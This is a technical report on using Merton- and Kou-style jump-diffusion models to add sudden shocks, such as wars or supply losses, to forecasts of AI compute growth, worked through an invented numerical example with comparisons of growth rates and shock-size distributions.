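# Jump-diffusion models of sudden drops in AI compute and capability growth

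## Smooth growth trends in AI and the shocks they leave out

A jump-diffusion model describes a quantity that follows a noisy trend and, at random moments, jumps by a large amount. The idea comes from finance, where Robert Merton in 1976 and Steven Kou in 2002 built such models to price options, because share prices move slightly on most days and crash on a few. The inputs to artificial intelligence may behave similarly. Researchers most closely track compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Compute has grown very fast for more than a decade, and forecasters usually extend that growth as a smooth curve. A war over Taiwan, a broken supply chain, a financial crisis or an order to stop training could interrupt that growth, and a jump-diffusion is one way to model such interruptions.

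The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example, and none of its numbers are estimates. In this section, the example's compute is the installed stock of AI chips. Without large shocks, compute quadruples every year, with small random variation of about 25% a year around that trend. Large shocks occur once every ten years on average, and each destroys half the compute.

### Growth on a logarithmic scale

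Something that quadruples each year grows from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 256, and passes a million by the tenth year. On an ordinary chart that fits all ten years, the first seven look almost flat. A logarithmic axis spaces equal multiples equally, so each quadrupling takes up the same height and steady growth becomes a straight line.

A chart of real training compute almost has to use a logarithmic scale, because the values differ so much. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, lists a small vision network from May 2010 that took 3.5 × 10^14 arithmetic operations to train. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10^26. On a linear axis with Grok 4 one metre above zero, the 2010 network would be less than a hundredth of an atom's width above zero.

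The slope of the line on the logarithmic chart is the log drift b, the yearly growth of the natural logarithm of compute on a path without shocks. If compute quadruples each year, b = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Losing half the stock moves the line down by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 whether the stock was one million chips or one hundred million, so a model of proportional shocks uses logarithms throughout.

The growth rate of compute depends on the kind of compute measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute, the computation used to train the largest language models, has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The central estimate corresponds to a doubling every 5.2 months, a log drift of 1.61 per year, and a rise of roughly 10,000-fold over the period.

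The world's installed stock of AI compute grows more slowly. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of that year, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip used as the common unit). Perhaps 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go into operation after sale, or about 12 million if they take six.

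Epoch AI finds that sales of new capacity have grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6× in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock's annual growth must gradually fall towards 2.5×. A stock that tripled to 20 million in 2025 gained about 13 million that year. If it gains 2.5 times as much in 2026, it will end the year near 53 million, 2.7 times where it began. A November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure, 2.6×, for the latest year's growth in compute capacity.

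So the invented quadrupling lies between the growth of the stock and that of the largest training runs.

### Small variation and sudden events

Brownian motion is the standard model of small continuous variation. In every short interval, it adds a random amount to the logarithm of compute, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero and independent of all earlier changes. Because independent changes partly cancel, their typical sum grows with the square root of time. If the typical change over one year (sigma) is 0.25, the typical change over four years is 0.5.

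Suppose the compute stock starts at 1. After a year the median path has reached 4, and about two in three paths lie between 3.1 and 5.1. After four years the median is 256, and about two in three paths lie between 155 and 422. Each path moves in tiny steps, so large sudden drops are extremely unlikely. Brownian motion of this size would need a move of 9.6 standard deviations to push compute to half its trend value within a single month, and the chance of that is below one in a billion trillion. A model in which a war could halve the stock in a month therefore needs a different source of randomness, because raising sigma until such months became plausible would make every ordinary month far too turbulent.

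The other source is a Poisson process, which counts events that arrive at a constant average rate, independently of when earlier ones arrived. With an arrival rate (lambda) of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one shock in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. Over ten years the expected number of shocks is one, but the chance of exactly one is only 37%. The chance of none is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Because arrivals are independent, the chance of a shock in the eleventh year is still 9.5% after ten years without one.

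### Three kinds of uncertainty in a forecast

A forecaster who draws a wide band around a growth curve could mean any of three things, and readers can't tell which from the band's width.

Forecasts of training compute are uncertain for three reasons. The first is that nobody knows the exact parameters. The underlying growth rate might be 4× or 6× a year, though it is assumed to stay the same throughout a run. Over five years, 4× growth multiplies compute by 1,024 and 6× growth by 7,776. More data would narrow this range. The second reason is small random variation within a run, which would remain even if the forecaster knew every parameter exactly. In the example, it typically moves compute up or down by a factor of 1.75 over five years. The third is rare large shocks within a run, whose effects are lopsided, unlike those of Brownian motion. In the example, 61% of five-year runs contain no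 shock, while the other 39% lose at least half their compute.

Lowering the growth rate to make up for omitted shocks can give the right average logarithm, but it misrepresents when the losses happen. A shock that halves the level lowers its logarithm by 0.693, so one shock in ten years takes 0.069 a year off the average log drift and turns growth of 4× into about 3.7×. In the example, runs lose nothing to shocks for years and then half at once, rather than 7% every year. Several years of fast growth would be good evidence against a danger of slow growth, but they are no evidence about the next shock if shocks follow a Poisson process with a known rate.

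### What the existing models include

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Its later quantitative model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It then adds the growth of compute and labour, and the feedback from AI systems speeding up AI research. The project accounts for uncertainty about the model's parameters with Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with different parameter settings. Its account of the model's three stages includes neither small random variation within a run nor sudden losses. The project does expect that growth in inputs may slow as chip production, investment and energy approach their limits, but this slowdown is gradual.

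Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then adjusted the model's results by hand to partly allow for the unforeseen, moving his median from late 2030 to mid 2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and possible shortages of data. The longer tail may include the risk of war, but readers can't tell how much of the tail reflects that risk.

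GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is an economic model of the same transition. In Epoch AI's documentation, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and output pays for more investment. The stock of physical compute obeys

dQ/dt = I·H − δ·Q

where Q is the computation that the installed chips can perform in a year, I is investment net of the costs of rapid expansion, H is the computation that a dollar buys, and δ is the rate at which chips wear out. The equation has no random term. With the same parameters and starting point it gives the same path every time, and the only loss in it is steady wear. A planner chooses the investment so as to maximise a household's welfare, and in these equations the planner never has to reckon with the sudden destruction of what it has bought. Uncertainty comes in through the parameters, as when the AI Futures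 Project quotes a GATE forecast of 2034 for artificial general intelligence at the model's median settings. GATE does have one part that a model of shocks could use. It makes fast expansion of the chip stock disproportionately expensive, so a large loss would be costly to make good quickly.

An older model by Tom Davidson follows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 samples of the model's parameter values. The results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, describes these samples as draws from Davidson's own beliefs. They give an 89% probability of full economic automation before 2100. That figure reflects Davidson's uncertainty about the parameters, so the other 11% is not an estimate of the chance that a catastrophe intervenes.

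Models from 2026 still leave out random shocks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) again samples parameters from prior distributions, and METR, which measures AI capabilities, makes its forecast for 2035 conditional on compute and algorithms improving at current rates. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also uses deterministic equations, in which the growth of an AI system's capability depends on the capability already reached. Ord notes in a footnote that richer equations would allow capability to dip for a while before it shoots upward, but the equations themselves would produce that dip, not an outside event.

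### The argument for declaring omitted shocks

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that it is perfectly reasonable to build a model without outside shocks, but that forecasters should say clearly when they have done so and estimate how likely the shocks are if the chances are significant.

The case for including shocks rests on forecasters' later dates for advanced AI. Most AI scenarios that contain a conflict between the United States and China make AI its cause. The author thinks that China might move against Taiwan for other reasons before either government takes advanced AI seriously, and cites prediction-market odds of 37% for an invasion before 2030. When many forecasters expected an AI takeoff around 2027, there was little time for an unrelated war to come first. Some of the people behind *AI 2027* have since moved their median dates for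 superintelligence into the 2030s, which leaves more time for such a war. At the invented arrival rate of 0.1 shocks per year, the chance of at least one shock is 18% over two years and 55% over eight, so an eight-year forecast that assumes no shock is more likely than not to be based on a false assumption.

As an example of the gap, the author notes that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts do not mention a conflict. The author claims no expertise on China, and conceded after comments that the later dates hold for only some of the forecasters, whose models still give substantial probability to superintelligence before 2030. The author adds that readers who are confident of such early dates should give the argument less weight. But the request for disclosure does not depend on the odds of this particular war. Some shocks of moderate size may hardly matter when the forecast range already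 runs from 2027 to 2085, but forecasters have to specify the rate and size of shocks to find out, which is most of what the author asks for.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that influential forecasting models lack independent validation. They call for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. They are most concerned about sudden gains in capability, but a sudden loss of inputs would call for the same kind of monitoring.

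### Which events count as shocks

A shock here means an event that removes a large fraction of compute, or of the capacity to produce it, in a short time relative to the forecast period. Examples include wars, blockades, the loss of a major chip plant or an irreplaceable supplier, a financial crisis that stops chip purchases, and a pause in training that a government imposes or a company is forced to make. Some shocks destroy existing chips, as when a data centre is bombed, while others, such as a financial crisis, leave them running.

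A gradual slowdown is not a shock, however important it may be. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by about a third each year. Within five years they would hold about 80%, and their compute could then scarcely grow faster than the whole industry's. The log drift would fall over several years, without a sudden loss. An irregularity in the data is not necessarily a shock either. Epoch AI sees hints that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

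Sudden changes can also be upward. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, a break that Epoch AI calls discontinuous. Merton's and Kou's models allow jumps in both directions, but this report focuses on drops.

Applying those processes to drops in AI inputs is an adaptation, and little has been published on it. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues list expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and scenario analysis as methods, but no jump processes. The mathematics carries over easily, but there is much less data to fit. An option trader can estimate a share's jumps from thousands of daily prices, whereas Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of AI chip sales begin in 2022 and number fewer than twenty.

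## Merton's equation rewritten for compute

The jump-diffusion model began as a correction to the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Their formula gives the price of a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. It assumes that the share price moves continuously, so the price can change only a little in a short enough interval. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, objected that share prices show far too many extreme changes for a continuous process of constant variance, and that anyone who watches the market has seen a price jump after an announcement.

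Merton separated ordinary price changes, caused by things like a temporary imbalance between buyers and sellers, from abnormal ones, caused by important news.

### The equation term by term

Merton wrote the proportional change in a share price S over an instant dt as

dS/S = (α − λk) dt + σ dZ + dq

Here Z is a Brownian motion and σ is its yearly size, so σ dZ is the ordinary variation. The term dq is zero except when important news arrives, which happens λ times a year on average. It then equals Y − 1, where Y is the price just after the news divided by the price just before it. A Y of 0.5 halves the price, and a Y of 1.2 raises it by a fifth. Merton draws each Y independently from the same distribution, and the lognormal is a convenient special case.

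The steady part of the growth is (α − λk) dt, where α is the share's total expected return, including jumps, and k is the average of Y − 1, the proportional change when a jump occurs. Subtracting λk removes the jumps' average contribution from the steady growth. If jumps are losses on average, k is negative, and the share must grow faster than α between jumps to average α overall.

For compute it is easier to work with logarithms from the start. Let C be compute, which in this section means the installed stock of AI chips, and let X be its natural logarithm. Then

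dX = b dt + σ dW + J dN

W is again a Brownian motion. N counts the shocks so far, so dN is 1 at the moment of a shock and 0 at all other times. J is the log jump, ln Y. In Merton's symbols, b = α − λk − σ²/2. In the invented example, b is 1.386, σ is 0.25, λ is 0.1 and J is always −0.693.

Each term simply adds something to X, so one solves the equation by adding up. After t years,

X(t) = X(0) + bt + σW(t) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N

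where N is the number of shocks up to then. Taking exponentials turns the sums into products:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(bt) × e^(σW(t)) × Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Y_N

Compute equals its starting level multiplied by a trend factor, a noise factor, and the fraction of compute that survives each shock so far. Suppose two shocks strike in ten years and the noise is at +0.3 at the end. The trend multiplies the stock by 1,048,576, the noise multiplies it by 1.35, and the two shocks together leave a quarter of it, so the stock ends at about 354,000 times its starting level.

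That figure is the same whether the shocks came in the first two years or the last two, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The equation also doesn't include any catch-up growth. After a shock, compute grows at the same rate as before from a lower base, so on a logarithmic chart the path continues parallel to the old one, 0.693 below it.

Economists already use this form for whole economies. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) models the logarithm of national output as the sum of last year's value, a constant, normally distributed noise, and a disaster term that is zero in most years and strongly negative in a few. Barro's disasters are world wars and depressions, which are more like the events that might halve the stock of AI chips than Merton's company news is.

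In AI forecasting, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) comes closest to the compute equation. It starts from a deterministic law in which AI research speeds itself up, then replaces continuous progress with separate improvements at random times. Its jumps go upward and make up the progress, whereas the jumps in the compute equation interrupt continuous progress.

### Three growth rates from one process

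Someone who asks how fast compute grows in the example could get three different answers, all of them correct.

Without shocks, the logarithm rises by b = 1.386 a year, and compute quadruples.

With shocks, average log growth falls by 0.069 a year, and the noise drops out because its average is zero:

average log growth = b + λ × E[J] = 1.386 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 1.317

where E[J] is the average log jump. A log growth of 1.317 corresponds to a factor of 3.73 a year.

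The last answer comes from averaging compute itself over many runs. Shocks take less from this average. A run has a 10% chance per year of losing half its compute, which costs the average 0.05 a year, not 0.069. The noise, meanwhile, adds to it. A log change of +0.25 multiplies compute by 1.284 and one of −0.25 multiplies it by 0.779, and the average of those two factors is 1.031, a gain of about 3%. The exact gain in log growth is σ²/2, or 0.031. So

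growth of average compute = b + σ²/2 + λ × E[Y − 1] = 1.386 + 0.031 − 0.050 = 1.368

which corresponds to a factor of 3.93 a year. This is Merton's α.

| Growth rate | Log growth per year | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shocks | 1.386 | 4.00 | 1,049,000 |
| Average of log compute | 1.317 | 3.73 | 524,000 |
| Average of compute | 1.368 | 3.93 | 869,000 |

The last two rows differ because halving and doubling change a logarithm by equal and opposite amounts, whereas the runs that end highest contribute most to an ordinary average. If two runs would both have reached 100 and one is halved, their ordinary average is 75, while the average of their logarithms corresponds to 70.7. The gap widens as the runs spread further apart over the years. After ten years, only about one run in three lies above the ordinary average of 869,000.

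Biologists found the same gap in animal and plant populations. In *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. *On geometric mean fitness* attributes the gap to Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. It adds that the type of organism with the highest expected growth factor does not always come to dominate in a fluctuating environment.

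An extreme version of the compute example, in which shocks still arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year but each one destroys all the chips, has the same property. Average compute would grow at a rate of 1.386 + 0.031 − 0.1 = 1.318 a year and multiply more than 500,000-fold over ten years, even though 63% of the runs would have no chips by then.

### Which rate to report

A forecaster of AI compute should normally report the rate based on average log growth, 3.73× in the example, because it describes a single long run. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (2012) makes this case for Brownian motion without jumps. It calls the average over many runs "essentially meaningless for a single realization" and shows that this average can grow exponentially while every individual path shrinks. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion for investors. Using the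 average over many runs to judge how one run grows over time gives too much weight to lucky fluctuations.

The argument applies more strongly to compute than to income, where economists have also used it. Under the same simple model of growth, *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* (2020) finds that income per head grows faster in the long run than any one person's income. Income per head is an actual average over the millions of people in a country. The world has only one stock of AI chips, with one history, so the average of 869,000 in the table exists only across imagined runs.

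The 3.93× rate is right for people who can bear the risk and whose gains or losses are proportional to compute, so "essentially meaningless" goes too far. For example, a large investor with a small stake in a chip supplier that earns a fixed margin per chip may reasonably care about expected compute. But 3.93× is the wrong rate for forecasting when compute will pass some threshold or how much there will be in 2035.

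The 3.73× rate is also limited, because it describes growth over long periods and most forecasts are short. Over a single year, nine runs in ten contain no shock, so the median run in the example grows 3.87-fold. Over ten years the median increase is about 551,000-fold, equivalent to 3.75× a year, and this annual rate moves closer to 3.73× as the period lengthens. In the extreme version, where shocks leave nothing, the average logarithm is minus infinity and cannot be used as a summary. The safest summary is the median for the date in question, together with the growth rate without shocks and the chance that no shock comes. For the ten-year example, these are a 551,000-fold increase, 4× a year and 37%.

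### Compensation and double counting

The term −λk in Merton's equation compensates for jumps by adjusting the steady growth so that the expected return stays at α however many jumps one adds. Merton holds α fixed because he wants to compare options on shares that differ only in their jumps. In one special case, the share price falls to zero at the first jump, and Merton finds that an option to buy such a share is worth more than an option to buy a share at the same price without this risk. This is because a share that may go to zero has to grow faster while it survives to keep the same expected return.

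If a forecaster copied the term without thinking, adding wars to the model would likewise raise its peacetime growth rate. Whether that is right depends on the historical record the forecaster used to estimate the trend.

If the record contains no shocks and compute quadruples each year, the slope of log compute, 1.386, is b. Adding shocks should lower the average log growth to 1.317, so the model needs no compensating term. A forecaster who added one to keep the average at 4× would have to raise growth between shocks to 4.29× a year, faster than any growth in the record.

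Suppose the record is long and already contains shocks at their usual rate, so its average log growth of 1.317 includes the losses. A forecaster who takes 1.317 as b and then adds shocks counts them twice, which lowers the forecast's average log growth to 1.248, or 3.48× a year. That is 0.069 a year too low. After ten years the gap is 0.693, so the forecast shows half as much compute as it should. Raising b to 1.386 before adding the shocks corrects this.

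The size of the compensation depends on how the forecaster measured the trend. Merton's λk keeps jumps from changing the average level, and in the example it comes to 0.05 a year. Forecasters of compute usually fit a straight line to logarithms, and a trend measured that way needs λ × E[J], which comes to 0.069 a year. Using Merton's figure instead would leave an error of 0.019 a year.

Real records are short and rarely match either case exactly. A ten-year record from the example could easily contain zero shocks or two. So the forecaster has to identify the shocks in the record, remove them, and measure b on what remains. If a record includes small disruptions but no large ones, only the large ones need adding.

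The record for AI compute looks much more like the case without shocks. Epoch AI's trend for frontier training compute begins in 2020, and the one sharp break in its data on chip sales was upward. At the example's arrival rate, the probability of six years without a shock is 55%. The trend therefore reflects growth in a quiet period, and shocks can be added to it without compensation. Merton describes option sellers in a similar position. They seem to earn more than a fair return in quiet periods, but occasional jumps bring large losses that cancel the apparent excess on average. A seller who judged the business by its quiet years would therefore overestimate its returns.

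Barro handles this correctly for national output. He takes steady growth of 2.5% a year per head from 1954–2004, when the G7 economies avoided major crises, and then adds disasters from the whole twentieth century. In his equations, expected growth in a sample without disasters exceeds true expected growth by the disaster probability times the average loss. With his figures of 1.7% a year and 29%, the difference is about half a percentage point a year.

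Barro also gives growth rates for 1890–2004, a period that includes both world wars and the Great Depression, so the prediction can be compared with what happened. The seven countries' growth rates average 2.7% a year in the calm sample and 2.1% in the long one. The gap of 0.6 percentage points is close to the predicted half point, but the agreement is partly luck. Japan grew by 4.3% a year in the calm sample and 2.7% in the long one, while the United States grew by 2.1% in both. Some of Japan's fast growth after 1954 was probably recovery from the war and catching up with richer countries, which a forecaster shouldn't project forward as a trend without shocks. Growth in a quiet period after a disaster may therefore overstate b.

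### What a forecast can leave out of option pricing

Black and Scholes found the price of an option by pairing it with the right number of shares, so that small gains on one cancel small losses on the other. The pair then carries no risk and must earn the same return as a safe bond, because otherwise traders could make a riskless profit. This condition determines the option's price, which does not depend on the expected return α.

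The argument fails when the share price can jump. Plotted against the share price, the option's value is a curve, and the value of a fixed holding of shares is a straight line that touches the curve at today's price. The two values stay close after a small price move but separate after a large one. When the size of the jump is uncertain, no mixture of shares and options removes the risk, however quickly the trader adjusts it. Most of Merton's paper is about how to price the option despite this risk.

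Forecasting compute doesn't involve replicating a contract, so it doesn't require hedging or the assumption that riskless profits are impossible. The growth rate doesn't appear in the Black–Scholes price, but it is the most important number in a compute forecast.

Raising the volatility in the continuous formula does little to protect a hedger against jumps, and this result carries over to compute. Merton noted that no finite volatility would have protected the seller of an option. In *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns*, Naik and Lee (1990) considered a trader who follows the Black–Scholes strategy in a market with an average of one jump a year. They measured the probability that a jump would force the trader to add cash worth more than 1% of the portfolio's initial value. It was at least 31% with the ordinary volatility and at least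 30% with a volatility raised to include the variance of the jumps.

The same approach fails for compute because it makes large, sudden drops far too unlikely. In the example, the total variance of log growth is σ² + λ × E[J²] = 0.0625 + 0.048, so a Brownian motion with σ = 0.33 and no shocks would have the same yearly variance. Under that Brownian motion, a halving within one month would be a 7.2-standard-deviation move, with a probability below one in a trillion. In the jump-diffusion model, the chance of a shock in any given month is 0.8%.

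Option pricing also uses risk-neutral probabilities, which a forecaster doesn't need because a forecast should use the real frequencies. Risk-neutral probabilities are artificial, adjusted so that every asset has the same expected return as a safe bond. An option's price is its expected payoff under these probabilities, discounted at the safe rate. Continuous models have only one such set of probabilities, but models with jumps can have many, as the lecture chapter *Pricing and Hedging in Jump Models* explains. The choice among them depends on how much investors dislike the risk of a jump.

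### Shocks to one firm and shocks to the whole market

Merton could not hedge the jumps away, so he assumed that investors could diversify them away. His examples of important news are the discovery of an oil well and the loss of a court case, which matter greatly to one company and hardly at all to the market. An investor who holds hedged positions in many companies will see some of them jump each month, but by the law of large numbers the total return becomes nearly certain. Investors then demand no extra return for bearing the jump risk. Under this assumption, the option price is an average of Black–Scholes prices for zero, one, two and more jumps, weighted by the Poisson probability of each number. Without it, Merton would have needed to know how much investors must be paid to accept jumps. He admitted that he knew of no evidence on whether companies' jumps are unrelated to the market.

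The assumption fits some losses of compute. Suppose ten companies each own a tenth of the world's AI chips, and each loses half its chips once in ten years on average. If the losses are unrelated, one company is hit about once a year and the world loses 5% of its chips. If a common cause such as a war hits all ten together, the world loses half its chips once in ten years on average. Average compute is the same in both cases, but the losses reduce typical log growth by about 0.051 a year when they are unrelated and 0.069 when they are shared.

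Most of the shocks considered here are shared across companies. If a war closed Taiwan's chip plants, buyers everywhere would lose supply together, and an investor could not avoid the loss by spreading money across AI companies. This removes Merton's justification for pricing but leaves the equation unchanged for forecasting, because estimating the probability of a loss doesn't require knowing what anyone would pay to avoid it. However, λ must be the rate of shocks to the world's total compute stock, since counting each company's shocks separately would greatly overstate how often half of that total disappears. Whether shared shocks arrive independently over time is a separate question.

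Naik and Lee took up the pricing problem that Merton had set aside. They considered options on the market portfolio, the sum of all shares. Merton's assumption that investors can diversify away jump risk must fail there, because the market itself jumps. They cited three studies from the 1980s that had found jumps in the returns of diversified portfolios. In their model of a simple economy, total dividends follow a jump-diffusion of the same form as Merton's, and the price of the market portfolio jumps whenever dividends do. Merton's equation therefore works for an aggregate, provided that jump risk is no longer treated as diversifiable.

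In their solution, the price of an option is its expected payoff, discounted at the safe rate, plus the covariance between the payoff and the value that people place on an extra unit of consumption. A put option costs more than its discounted expected payoff because it pays when the market has fallen and people most need money. A call option costs less than its discounted expected payoff because it pays in good times.

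The adjustment came to between 14% and 27% of the option's price when jumps were fairly small and occurred once every four years on average, and to between 19% and 40% when they were larger and occurred once a year. Naik and Lee chose these parameters as plausible values rather than estimating them from data, and the percentages also include the premium for ordinary variation. But they are large enough to show that an option's price can be a poor guide to the probability of a crash.

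*A Modern View on Merton's Jump-Diffusion Model* (Cheang and Chiarella, 2011) gives formulas for the difference between real-world jumps and the jumps implied by option prices. Merton assumes that jump risk carries no premium, so his arrival rate is the same in both. If investors demand payment for that risk, the arrival rate and the distribution of jump sizes in the pricing formula can both differ from the true ones. For example, suppose each shock halves everyone's wealth, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to people with half the wealth. If shocks really come at 0.1 a year, options will have the prices one would expect if shocks came at 0.2 a year and nobody minded the risk. A forecaster who inferred the rate from those prices and used it unadjusted in the compute equation would predict two shocks a decade when the true average is one.

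## Choosing the distribution of shock sizes

So far, every shock in the invented example has destroyed exactly half of compute, which here means the installed stock of AI chips. Real shocks would vary in size. An earthquake might ruin a few data centres, while a world war might ruin most. To model both, a forecaster has to choose a distribution for the surviving fraction Y, or equivalently for its logarithm J.

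Merton allowed almost any distribution of shock sizes. He required only that the values of Y be drawn independently from the same distribution, and that Y be zero or more and have an upper limit. The lognormal distribution, which he used as a special case, strictly breaks the last condition because it has no upper limit.

In the example, average log growth is 1.317 a year for any distribution of shock sizes with an average log jump of −0.693. The distribution's shape affects other results, such as how often a single shock destroys more than 90% of the chips and whether some "disasters" increase the number of chips.

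### A fixed fraction

In the simplest case, every shock destroys the same share L, so Y = 1 − L and J = ln(1 − L). L is the only parameter, and the worst shock is no larger than the average one. If each shock halves the stock, it takes four shocks to destroy more than 90% of it.

A fixed fraction is a reasonable model of a single event whose damage the forecaster can work out beforehand. If a fifth of the world's AI chips were in one region and a war destroyed them all, Y would be 0.8 and J would be −0.223. A forecaster with several such events in mind can give each its own fraction and arrival rate. For instance, losses of 20% might arrive at a rate of 0.08 a year and losses of 90% at 0.02. Shocks would still arrive at a total rate of 0.1 a year, but one in five would be a 90% loss. But such a list omits any event the forecaster didn't think of, and the worst shocks may be among those.

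### The lognormal

In the usual version of Merton's model, J follows a bell curve:

f(j) = exp(−(j − m)² / (2s²)) / (s√(2π))

where m is the average log jump and s is its standard deviation. Y is then lognormal, with a median of e^m and an average of e^(m + s²/2).

The lognormal is popular largely because it is easy to calculate with. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so if n shocks occur in t years, log compute is normal with mean X(0) + bt + nm and variance σ²t + ns². The probability that compute is below a given level is then the average of these normal probabilities over all possible n, weighted by the Poisson probability of each n. A spreadsheet can calculate this without simulation.

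A bell curve extends in both directions, so it allows gains as well as losses. If the mean m is −0.693 and the standard deviation s is 0.693, zero lies one standard deviation above the mean. Then 16% of the shocks are gains, and 2.3% of them at least double the stock, which no war or earthquake does.

A smaller s would make gains rarer. At s = 0.231, a third of the average log loss, only about one shock in 740 is a gain. But about two shocks in three destroy between 37% and 60% of the chips, and a loss above 90% practically never happens. Because s sets the spread on both sides of the average, the forecaster can't remove the absurd gains without removing the extreme losses, which were the reason for letting shock sizes vary.

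### Kou's double exponential

Kou's *A Jump-Diffusion Model for Option Pricing* (2002) replaced the bell curve with two exponential curves placed back to back:

f(j) = p × η₁ × e^(−η₁j) for j ≥ 0

f(j) = (1 − p) × η₂ × e^(η₂j) for j < 0

Here p is the probability that a jump is upward. η₁ and η₂ determine how quickly larger jumps become rarer in each direction, and the average log jump is 1/η₁ upward and 1/η₂ downward. A forecaster can therefore set the share of jumps that are gains, the average gain and the average loss separately. With p = 0.1, η₁ = 4 and η₂ = 1.443, one jump in ten is a gain, with an average log size of 0.25, and the rest are losses that average 0.693.

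The exponential distribution is memoryless, so knowing that a shock has already destroyed half the chips doesn't help predict how much of the other half it will destroy. If the average log loss is 0.693, which is one halving, 37% of losses exceed one halving, 37% of those exceed two, and 37% of those exceed three. Under the lognormal with the same average log loss and a standard deviation of 0.693, these chances shrink at each step. Half of all shocks exceed one halving, 32% of those exceed two, 14% of those exceed three, and 6% of those exceed four.

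Nobody knows which pattern fits disasters affecting AI infrastructure. A war that has destroyed half the data centres may escalate, or the attackers may already have hit everything within reach. The memoryless tail is the more cautious assumption. It also makes the mathematics easier, and Kou and Wang used it in 2003 to derive exact results on when a process first reaches a given level.

Kou requires η₁ to be greater than 1. The reason lies in the conversion from logarithms back to levels. If upward log jumps are exponential with rate η₁, the chance that a jump multiplies the level by more than u is u^(−η₁), and the average multiplier is

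E[Y | jump upward] = η₁ / (η₁ − 1)

At η₁ = 2 the average upward jump doubles the level, and at η₁ = 1.1 it multiplies the level by 11. At η₁ = 1 the average is infinite, even though only half of the upward jumps more than double the level and only a quarter more than quadruple it. Multipliers between 1 and 2 contribute 0.693 to the average, as do those between 2 and 4, those between 4 and 8, and every later doubling of the range, so the sum grows without limit. If the average price were infinite, an option's value could not be calculated. Merton had objected in a footnote to one of the heavy-tailed alternatives to his own model because it implied an infinite expected return.

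Downward jumps need no such condition, because the surviving fraction lies between 0 and 1, so its average is finite. A forecaster who reports only medians and average logarithms could also drop the condition on upward jumps, since the average log jump is finite for any positive η₁, but average compute would then have no meaning.

### Losses only

If p is zero, only the downward half of Kou's distribution remains, with a single parameter η. The log jump is always negative, and the surviving fraction has a very simple distribution:

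P(Y ≤ y) = y^η for y between 0 and 1

The surviving fraction y has density η × y^(η − 1) and average η / (η + 1). When η is 1, every surviving fraction is equally likely. The probability is concentrated near complete destruction when η is below 1 and near small losses when η is above 1. For an average log jump of −0.693, η must be 1/0.693 = 1.443. The average surviving fraction is then 0.59 and the median is 0.62.

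This one-sided distribution produces no absurd gains, but it does produce many trivial shocks. With η = 1.443, 14% of shocks destroy less than a tenth of the chips, which hardly meets the definition of a shock as a large sudden loss. One remedy is to count only shocks above a minimum size. If that minimum is a 20% loss, 72% of the original shocks remain, so the arrival rate falls from 0.1 to 0.072 a year. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the log loss beyond the minimum still averages 0.693. Adding the minimum log loss of 0.223 gives an average total of 0.916.

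The model of large losses is unchanged, but the arrival rate and the size distribution have to come from the same definition of a shock. A forecaster who combined the new average of 0.916 with the old rate of 0.1 would predict 38% too many severe shocks.

### Two distributions with the same mean and spread

An exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean, so the one-sided exponential with an average log jump of −0.693 can be compared directly with the lognormal that has m = −0.693 and s = 0.693. The two distributions give J the same mean and variance but have few other properties in common.

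| Share of shocks | Lognormal | One-sided exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Increase compute | 16% | 0% |
| Destroy less than a tenth | 4% | 14% |
| Destroy more than half | 50% | 37% |
| Destroy more than 90% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Destroy more than 99% | practically zero | 0.13% |

The median loss is 50% under the lognormal and 38% under the exponential, but extreme losses are more common under the exponential. Losses above 90% are three and a half times as common, and losses above 99% occur about once in 800 shocks, compared with about once in 120 million under the lognormal. A few dozen disasters would be unlikely to include even one loss above 99%, so the data could not show which figure is right, and the estimate would depend on the forecaster's choice of distribution.

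The difference is smaller for total damage over a decade. At 0.1 shocks a year, both distributions give a 7.5% chance that compute ends the decade more than 90% below its path without shocks. Most of that probability comes from decades with two or three shocks, and their sum depends mainly on the mean and variance of each. If every shock halves the stock, the chance is only 1.9%. So for a ten-year forecast, letting shock sizes vary matters far more than the choice between these two distributions. The chance of total damage above 99% still differs by a factor of about two, rather than thousands, at 0.4% under the lognormal and 0.7% under the exponential.

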